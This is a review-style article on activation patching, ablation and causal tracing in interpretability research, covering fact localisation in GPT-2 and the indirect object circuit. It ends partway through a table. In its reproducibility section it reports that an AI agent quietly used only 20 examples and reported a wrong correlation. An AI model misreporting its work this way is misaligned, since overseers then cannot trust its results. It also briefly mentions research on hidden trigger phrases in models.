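# Conflicting and non-replicating results from activation interventions in interpretability research

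## How activation interventions work and what it means for a result to replicate

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network do and how they combine to produce its outputs. Developers design the training process, but the network learns its own way of doing the task, so researchers have to work backwards from the finished model. One of their main tools is the activation intervention. An activation is the set of numbers a network computes at some internal point while it processes an input. Researchers overwrite those numbers while the model is running, let it finish, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the part they altered plays a causal role in that output, which observation alone could not establish.

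Researchers have used the method to make detailed claims about where language models store facts and how they keep track of names, but it has also led to disagreements. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied how they altered the prompt and measured the effect, and found that in several settings these choices changed which parts of a model appeared to matter. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list cases where different approaches to one phenomenon yielded different interpretations, and complain that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. Some of these conflicts come from mistakes, but many arise because two reasonable interventions can measure different things.

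### The parts of a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their output to the vector they receive, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw score that is higher for more probable next tokens.

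Much of this literature studies GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so every component has a connection, or edge, to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges. Overwriting one head's output therefore also changes the input to every later component, and those components may respond to the change.

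### Three ways to intervene

The most controlled intervention, activation patching, replaces an activation with the value it took in another run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), an often-cited practical guide, describes the procedure. The experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one key respect, runs the model on the first, and saves its activations. They then run the model on the second prompt while overwriting one activation with its saved value, and repeat this for every component of interest.

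The second prompt determines which components the experiment can identify. A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" is processing an English sentence, a landmark and a question about location. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation identifies those that respond to the language. The experiment will miss a component that behaves identically on both prompts, even if the model depends on it heavily, because patching it changes nothing.

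A cruder option is to replace the activation with a constant, either zero (zero ablation) or its average over a dataset (mean ablation). Zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a component outputs roughly 10 on every input, later layers have adapted to that value, and removing it can break the model even when the component carries no information about the task. Mean ablation avoids the worst of this problem, but *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that both constants take the model too far from activations it could produce. Patching with values from another prompt tends to keep the model closer to normal operation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this resample ablation. They point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that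 varies across the chosen prompts.

Researchers can also add a vector to an activation without otherwise changing it. This is called steering, and the added vector is called a steering vector. Steering can show that adding a vector in some direction changes what the model writes, but this does not by itself show that the model uses that direction when no vector is added.

Researchers often use two refinements of patching. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction within an activation to patch. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, which takes far fewer runs than patching every edge individually.

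### One patch in numbers

Zhang and Nanda use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The first is the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study (the answer "Paris"), and the second is the corrupted prompt. The logits below are invented but realistic in size.

| Run | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15.0 | 10.0 | +5.0 |
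| Corrupted prompt | 10.5 | 13.5 | −3.0 |
| Corrupted prompt, one MLP output patched from the clean run | 13.0 | 12.0 | +1.0 |

The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. The share that the patch restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 4/8 = 0.5

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it brought back the full clean behaviour. This MLP restores half.

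The same patch gets a different score when measured by probability. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Paris" would be 99.3% on the clean prompt, 4.7% on the corrupted one and 73.1% after the patch, so the patch would restore 72% of the gap. The score is 100% when measured by accuracy, because the top answer has flipped to "Paris". The model and the patch are the same under all three metrics. Probability grows exponentially with the logits, so it exaggerates changes near the point where the top answer flips, and accuracy changes only at that point.

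Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, mainly because components add to the logits roughly linearly, and also because it cancels anything that raises both answers equally. But it can also rise when only the wrong answer's logit falls. If a patch leaves "Paris" at 10.5 and drops "Rome" from 13.5 to 9.5, the logit difference is again +1 and the restored share again one half, though the patch may simply have damaged the model. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits as well, and computing several metrics, since the extra ones take almost no additional compute.

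### Denoising and noising

The patch above put a clean value into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising puts the corrupted value into a clean run and measures the damage. If a network only added up its components' contributions, the two effects would be equal in size and opposite in sign. A component that contributed 4 logits more on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one would restore 4 logits in denoising and remove 4 in noising.

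In real networks, noising and denoising the same component can give different results. Suppose that noising the Eiffel Tower MLP lowers the clean logit difference only from +5 to +4. Noising then removes an eighth of the gap between the two prompts, whereas denoising restored half of it. Both experiments worked correctly, but some other component probably carries the same information and compensates for the loss.

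Heimersheim and Nanda explain the asymmetry with two imaginary circuits, an AND circuit and an OR circuit. In both, components A and B feed component C, and only C feeds the output. C switches on in the AND circuit only if A and B are both on, and in the OR circuit if at least one of them is on. A and B are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one.

| Component patched | AND circuit, denoising | AND circuit, noising | OR circuit, denoising | OR circuit, noising |
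|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no effect | breaks the behaviour | restores the behaviour | no effect |
| B | no effect | breaks the behaviour | restores the behaviour | no effect |
| C | restores the behaviour | breaks the behaviour | restores the behaviour | breaks the behaviour |
| Components found | C only | A, B and C | A, B and C | C only |

In the AND circuit, denoising component A alone does not restore the behaviour because B is still off, but noising A breaks it, so A is necessary but not sufficient. In the OR circuit, denoising A restores the behaviour, and noising A has no effect because B is still on, so A is sufficient but not necessary. Denoising therefore tests sufficiency and noising tests necessity, and the result of one test does not determine the result of the other. An analyst who only denoises will miss A and B in the AND circuit, and one who only noises will miss them in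 the OR circuit, even though both analysts' measurements are correct.

Patching a component and deleting it outright differ in the same way. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this difference for ablations of a model's weights. The effect of a patch depends on how much the component's value differs between the two prompts, while the effect of an ablation depends on how large the value is on the current prompt. Without further assumptions, neither quantity bounds the other.

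The result for component C also needs careful interpretation, since patching C restores the behaviour in both circuits. A late component's clean activation already includes the effects of the clean components before it, so patching it in restores those effects too. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words into the answer. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", but it would be wrong to infer that the head is irrelevant or that the neuron produces the answer by itself.

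There is evidence that real models contain both structures. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They ran circuit discovery once with noising and once with denoising, then sorted the edges by which search found them. They used the label AND for edges found only by noising, OR for edges found only by denoising, and ADDER for edges found by both, meaning independent contributions that sum. They then checked the labels by removing either one or two edges into the same component, and the results fit. For AND edges, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR edges, removing one did little, and for ADDER edges, removing two did much more than removing one. The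 sorting assumes that the two searches should return equally many edges; if one returns far more, some ADDER edges get the wrong label.

The OR edges mostly came from backups, which are components with the same function. Researchers had already found backups in GPT-2 small. When they ablated one of the heads that copy the right name to the output, another head that had been doing little compensated for the loss. This compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate of about 70%, which means that ablating the original head shows only about 30% of its real effect.

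*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it and the effect carries over to new examples. A whole circuit can meet this standard, but a single head with a good backup cannot, even if it contributes to the behaviour on every prompt.

### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit, in this literature, is a subset of a model's components, or of the edges between them, that researchers claim produces a behaviour. To test one, they ablate everything outside it and see how well the remainder performs. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues compute it as

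faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where b is the full model's score on the clean prompts, b′ its score on the corrupted prompts, and m the score on the clean prompts when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. This is the formula for a single patch again, applied to a whole circuit. They looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 85%. The formula is still in use: *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) applies it and reports the smallest circuit that reaches each of several targets, instead of trusting one cutoff.

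Not everyone subtracts the corrupted baseline. According to Miller and colleagues, the original study of the indirect object task measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. With the Eiffel Tower numbers, a circuit with a logit difference of +4 scores 7/8, or 87.5%, if the baseline is subtracted and 4/5, or 80%, if it isn't. Only the first score passes an 85% threshold.

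A circuit can also score high on faithfulness while missing much of the mechanism. Some heads make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out can score above 100% even if it lacks many of the helpful parts. In the OR circuit, one analyst could keep A and C and another B and C, and both circuits would be perfectly faithful while leaving out half of the mechanism. Chen and colleagues say such circuits lack completeness, which they test by removing the circuit from the model. If the behaviour survives, the circuit left out something important. In their experiments, searching in both directions made circuits more complete and less variable across random seeds. Faithfulness barely changed, which they acknowledge makes it hard to show that the more complete circuits are better.

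### The choices in every experiment

Anyone who runs an activation intervention has to settle at least six things.

| Choice | Common options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A layer, head, MLP or neuron, or a single edge | Patching a head changes the input of everything after it; patching an edge changes the input of one receiver |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, value from another prompt, random noise | How much information disappears, and how abnormal the model's state becomes |
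| Direction | Denoising or noising | Whether the result concerns sufficiency or necessity |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those in the hypothesis | Whether the test covers where in the sentence a component acts |
| Metric | Logit difference, probability, accuracy, or KL divergence (how far the whole output distribution has moved) | How much credit a partial effect receives |
| Prompts | Which words differ between clean and corrupted | Which information the experiment can detect |

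To test a whole circuit, researchers can either corrupt everything outside it or run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations. Both methods compare the result with the full model, but the second can let clean information leak through edges outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared the ablation methods of seven earlier works and found no two alike.

Prompts are probably the easiest of these choices to overlook. For example, a study might start from the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". If the altered prompt uses different names, patching finds where the model represents the names themselves. Reversing the order of John and Mary in the first sentence finds components that track position, and changing the second "John" to "Alice" finds those that detect a repeated name. All three are reasonable ways to study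 the same task, but there is no reason to expect them to identify the same heads.

### Three meanings of replication

Researchers use the word "replicate" to mean different things, and the official definitions do not help much. The Turing Way, a community handbook on research practice, records that the Association for Computing Machinery adopted definitions of "reproducible" and "replicable" that reversed an older pair from 1992. Disputes about activation interventions involve three questions, and it is clearest to give each its own word.

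A result *reproduces* if the same code and data give it again. This is the weakest standard, and published work often fails to meet it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated evaluator and ran it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by human researchers. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. One failed checklist item was enough to count, and most failures were broken code, missing packages or missing files, so the figure sounds worse than it is. A few failures were more serious. In one project by an AI agent, a correlation reported as 0.66 came out at 0.72 on the rerun because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without reporting it.

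A result is *robust* if another defensible method also produces it on the same model and task. The AND and OR circuits show how a result can fail this test even when nobody has made a mistake. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven defensible choices of method on GPT-2 small, and the median pair of resulting circuits shared only 4% of their edges. When a result is not robust, the remedy is often to narrow the claim, from "this head matters" to "restoring this head is enough on these prompts".

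A result *generalises* if it holds on new prompts or in other models. (The Turing Way applies the word only to findings that are also robust.) Patching results describe only the prompts in the experiment, so every broader claim needs its own test. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field lacks principles for deciding which parts of a mechanistic claim to expect in a second model. A replication study can test both whether the original result holds and whether it generalises. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) first tries to verify a published account of how models weigh facts against contradicting statements in the prompt, then tests it on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with restructured prompts.

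Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a result will pass the others. In the OR circuit, noising component A leaves the behaviour intact on every rerun and on every new prompt of the same kind, so the finding that the model can do without A reproduces and generalises. But denoising A alone restores the behaviour just as reliably.

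## Where GPT-2 stores facts: noise and word replacement give different answers

One of the best-known claims from activation patching is that GPT-2 XL (the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2) recalls a fact in the MLPs of its middle layers while processing the last token of the subject's name. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) reached this conclusion in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, then changed individual facts by editing one of those MLPs. Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the locating step with a different kind of corrupted prompt, and the peak that had pointed to the middle layers was barely visible.

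### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng and colleagues called their method causal tracing. It needs one prompt per fact, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle", and three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual and the experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so the model will probably lose the answer.
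3. In the restored run the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one clean activation, at one token and one layer, and lets the rest of the computation follow from it.

Although this method adds noise, it is denoising in the sense used above, because it puts a clean value into a corrupted run. An activation's indirect effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle". Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps these effects across the model.

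Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring activations in the final layers at the last token of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. The new finding was a strong effect much earlier, at the last token of the subject, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 of 48 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring the residual stream also restores everything that earlier layers added to it, so Meng and colleagues tested MLP and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, the average recovery peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs.

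As a check, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" restored a clean state at the last token of the subject while holding the MLPs there at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern. Based on these results, the paper proposed that each middle MLP takes in an encoding of the subject and adds remembered properties of that subject to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. It also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

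Their second line of evidence was an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The last step of an MLP multiplies a vector by a weight matrix W. ROME treats W as a lookup table, in which a key vector k representing the subject retrieves a value vector v representing its properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes a key k\* from the MLP's activations on the subject's name, searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces W with

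Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the edit inserts the new association. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, keeps the disturbance to other keys small. On a question-answering benchmark of 10,000 records, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time, and ordinary fine-tuning did so 99.6% of the time. But on a harder set of false statements, only ROME's edits both carried over to rewordings and left answers about other subjects unchanged. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts.

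### The same test with a real subject

Zhang and Nanda kept the same design but corrupted prompts by replacing the subject with another real one instead of adding noise. They drew 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' data, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, and each served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. They then restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five adjacent layers at a time.

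With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With a replaced subject there was no salient peak there, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, noise gave a peak 2 to 5 times as high. GPT-2 large, a smaller model in the same family, behaved similarly. A researcher choosing a layer to study from the noise results would pick one near 16, and from the replacement results would have little reason to prefer any middle layer. (The first few layers scored high either way, because the first MLP in GPT-2 matters for almost every task.)

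Noise does not always exaggerate how concentrated the effects are. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on addition and subtraction, token replacement gave a sharper concentration than noise, by a factor of up to 4. On multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda decline to call the noise results illusory or overly inflated, but they warn that noise could conceivably produce such results. They recommend replacing tokens whenever possible and using noise when no comparable word of the right token length exists.

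### Different attention heads on a second task

They ran a second comparison on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where the model must name the person who receives something. They corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, either by adding noise to it or by swapping in the other name. They patched each of the 144 attention heads in turn, across 500 prompts, and flagged a head if its effect was two standard deviations from the average. In the table, 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9.

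| Metric | Helpful heads, replacement | Helpful heads, noise | Harmful heads, replacement | Harmful heads, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 10.7 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 10.7, 11.10 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

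The lists of heads found with noise and with word replacement overlap a good deal, and every head on them belongs to the previously published circuit for this task. With logit difference, the lists differ only in head 3.0. With KL divergence, noise misses head 8.10 and head 9.9, one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. Noise also makes head 0.10 look harmful, although the earlier work found that it helps.

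Using probability as the metric can hide a component such as head 11.10. After word replacement, the average probability of the original answer is only 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than that. Patching head 11.10 lowers it by 0.022, just short of the cutoff of 0.027. After noise, the probability is still 0.13, which leaves room for a drop large enough to detect. Logit difference has no lower bound, and it detects the head under both corruptions.

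Which word Zhang and Nanda corrupted mattered at least as much as how they corrupted it. None of the six combinations in the table found the other two heads that copy the name, 9.6 and 10.0. When they corrupted the first mentions of both names instead, five of the six combinations found all three name-copying heads. On another task, in which the model completes a range of years, noise and replacement flagged mostly different heads, and only the replacement results agreed with earlier findings.

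### Why the corruptions disagree

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that it never enters on real text. Other interventions can do this too. The paper's evidence comes from the three heads that copy the name. On a clean prompt, these heads give the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. When a real name replaces the repeated one, the right answer changes and the heads switch their attention to the new answer, so the mechanism still works. With noise, they give 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other.

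A repair experiment fits this explanation. A group of earlier heads largely determines where the copying heads attend. When a name was replaced, restoring this group's clean outputs recovered the entire logit difference (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery). When noise was added, the same repair recovered 0.49 and the copying heads' attention stayed abnormal, which suggests that noise reaches them by other routes. The explanation for head 0.10 may be simpler, since it is in the first layer and reads the noisy embeddings directly.

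This is decent evidence that noise disturbs GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, though Zhang and Nanda call it tentative. It does not show that the same disturbance explains the peak for facts in GPT-2 XL.

Noise and replacement also remove different information, which could produce a gap even if the model worked normally under both. The Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple are both famous landmarks in cities, so an MLP that recognised landmarks would have nearly the same activations on either prompt, and patching it would have little effect. Noise can also destroy the landmark information, in which case restoring the same MLP would help. If so, part of the taller peak reflects a real contribution from the middle layers, though not one specific to Paris.

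The amount of noise matters too. Meng and colleagues reported that their results held under different noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn in their 2024 guide that with slightly less noise than ROME uses, the model can sometimes still recover the right answer. They also wrote that the technique had seen little recent use.

Researchers who still use noise can easily check whether it affects their conclusions by rerunning the experiment with neutral words instead. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies hidden trigger phrases that make a model change language. With noise, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags in 6 of 10 test cases. Such broken output widens the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which is the denominator of every recovery score. Rerunning with neutral words changed none of the study's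 structural conclusions. However, the study tested a different task, so this result is little evidence about how noise affects research on facts.

### Metric and window size

Meng and colleagues measured probability and restored several adjacent MLPs at once. Both choices made their result look sharper.

To test the metric, Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs at every token of the prompt. They summed the effects over all layers at the subject's last token, then divided by the same sum for the subject's middle tokens.

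| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject replaced | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When effects are measured by logit difference, the last token stands out much less, and with noise it has a smaller effect than the middle tokens. Replacing the subject weakens the claim about layers but strengthens the claim about tokens, because it gives higher ratios than noise does under both metrics.

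To test the effect of restoring several layers at once, Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs one at a time and summed the effects of neighbouring layers. If layers acted independently, this sum would match the effect of restoring the whole window. With noise corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, restoring the window gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Single layers showed only a weak peak at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a block of layers may stop corrupted information from passing between them, or that the layers may jointly do something that none does alone. In either case, the peak describes the whole window. A ten-layer window covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, so a peak centred on layer 15 is poor evidence that layer 15 itself matters.

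### Is the located layer the best one to edit?

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should presumably work best in that place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact, where Meng and colleagues had compared averages. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and measured how much of the lost probability the MLPs around each layer restored. Then they ran ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers, trying to insert a false answer each time, and scored the edits by

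rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer.

At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts that traced strongly to that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts traced to places well outside the layers that editing methods normally target, for instance to layers 16–20, but edits to the usual layers still worked.

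ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure is probably the difference between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. The conclusion does not depend on that comparison alone, though. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points. It helped most when they added the same noise to the subject during editing. Reruns with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and zero ablation gave similar results.

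Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and editing are used to answer different questions, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing measures where information about a fact is present during a run, while editing tests where a change to the weights will best alter the output. A strong edit at one layer could override what other layers have contributed. Defenders of tracing, including Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, have made the same argument. It also fits the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP could hold any fact, since edits would then be expected to succeed at many layers.

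But if locating and editing are separate questions, the success of ROME no longer confirms the location that causal tracing found. Wang and Veitch (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location, and showed that such edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model towards the desired behaviour. They argue that a successful local edit provides little or no evidence that the behaviour resides there. The claim about where GPT-2 stores facts therefore rests mainly on the tracing experiments.

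### Later tests of the claim

In noise-based tracing, MLPs in the early to middle layers, at the subject's last token, still contribute heavily to recall on average. Later work gives much less support to the narrower claim that a particular fact can be assigned to a particular layer.

Saynova and colleagues examined differences between prompts that averaging hides. Of the 1,209 prompts in the dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, they judged that 510 probably allowed a shortcut, such as guessing a nationality from a name, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. They built new sets of prompts that separated exact recall from shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text, and repeated causal tracing with the original settings. Of these sets, only exact recall produced the clear peak in the middle MLPs. A mixed sample also produced it, though two thirds of its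 prompts were guesses or shortcuts. The pattern was the same in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These results support the original account for facts that a model has memorised, but they do not settle the disagreement with Zhang and Nanda, because the experiments still used noise to corrupt the prompts.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies noise-based tracing to four newer models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four have an early site at the subject's last token, carried mainly by MLPs. Two of them, Qwen and Dream, also share a smaller early contribution from attention, probably because Dream's developers initialised it from Qwen. *PRISM Edit* (2026), which edits facts that change over time, takes as given that causal tracing has localised recall to early MLPs. The survey *Locate, Steer,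 and Improve* (2026) calls causal methods of this kind the gold standard for localisation.

The exact layer is much less stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring such experiments, includes a demonstration that traces one fact with three prompts. Tracing put "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". So small a demonstration shows only that the layer can change with the wording. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), the traced layer depends on how a prompt expresses a rule. The effect peaks in the middle layers for worked instances and earlier for formulas and verbal descriptions.

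Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) make the most direct challenge, without using noise, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They searched for a minimal set of layers that must process the real subject for the model to answer "German", and fed the other layers activations from a matching prompt about Bill Gates. On average, the subject's representation was ready by about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, which agrees with earlier work that placed it early. But it nearly always took several layers to build, and 33% of the sets in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer along the way. For about 80% of prompts, a second, deeper set of layers also worked.

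Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". They suggest that the mismatch Hase and colleagues found could arise if recall takes several steps, because an edit could then succeed by interfering with any necessary step, wherever the knowledge is stored. However, they patched whole layers, so their main results do not separate MLPs from attention. They also do not know whether the models use the deeper sets in normal operation.

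Hochman and colleagues' own results also depended partly on the intervention. When they filled the skipped layers with the subject's most recent representation instead of activations from the Bill Gates prompt, the number of layers needed barely changed, but the deeper set in Llama finished at layer 17.7 on average, up from 13.9. They suspect that the conflicting activations had forced the model to compute the answer earlier.

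## One circuit, many faithfulness scores: indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The disagreement about facts is largely about which layers matter. Researchers have a much more detailed account of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, but tests of that account still give conflicting results. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit for the task and reported that it achieves 87% of the full model's performance. When Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other reasonable ablations, its score varied substantially, and some versions of the test put it above 100% or below 0%.

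Backup components raise a separate problem for tests of individual heads, because they can hide much of what an ablated head contributes.

### The task and the proposed circuit

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the indirect object is "Mary" and the subject, "John", appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% on the task, presumably because it requires the indirect object to beat every other word, not just the subject.

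One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. According to Wang and colleagues, 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
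| Induction heads | 4 | Send the same signal, using what the previous token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Contribute little until someone ablates the name movers, then take over part of their role |

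Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. It replaces a head's activation with its value from another prompt, but passes the change to only one chosen destination. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most, so they identified these heads as the name movers. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and kept working backwards in the same way.

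Some of Wang and colleagues' evidence does not depend on any faithfulness score. The S-inhibition heads appear to transmit both the position of the first "John" and the name itself. When they patched in outputs from prompts where both signals were reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Reversing only the position signal lowered the difference to −0.99, and reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77.

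The account also predicts more errors when both names appear twice. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

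### How the circuit scored 87%

To measure faithfulness, "Interpretability in the Wild" kept each head in the circuit only at the token positions where it is supposed to act and ablated all other heads and positions. MLPs ran as normal. The paper replaced each ablated activation with its average over prompts that had the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". An average over the original prompts would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, and detecting the repeat is part of the circuit's task. The logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10, leaving 87% of the original.

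Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit for comparison, leaving out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few other heads. Its logit difference came closer to the full model's, within about 0.1.

Wang and colleagues also tested completeness, in a stricter form than the one Chen and colleagues used later. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. The two performed alike when the set was random or was a whole group, such as all the name movers. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps in performance, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Few of these sets had an obvious interpretation. The smaller circuit did about as badly in this search, and worse on the random sets and whole groups.

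### The same circuit under other ablations

Miller and colleagues define an ablation of a circuit by six choices. Four apply to any activation intervention: the size of the component, the replacement value, the token positions and the direction. The other two are whether to replace a component's whole output, a single edge or an entire path from input to output, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

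The table gives the settings that they attribute to seven earlier studies.

| Subject of the study | Replaced component | Replacement value | Token positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads and neurons | Clean prompt | All | Restore the circuit |
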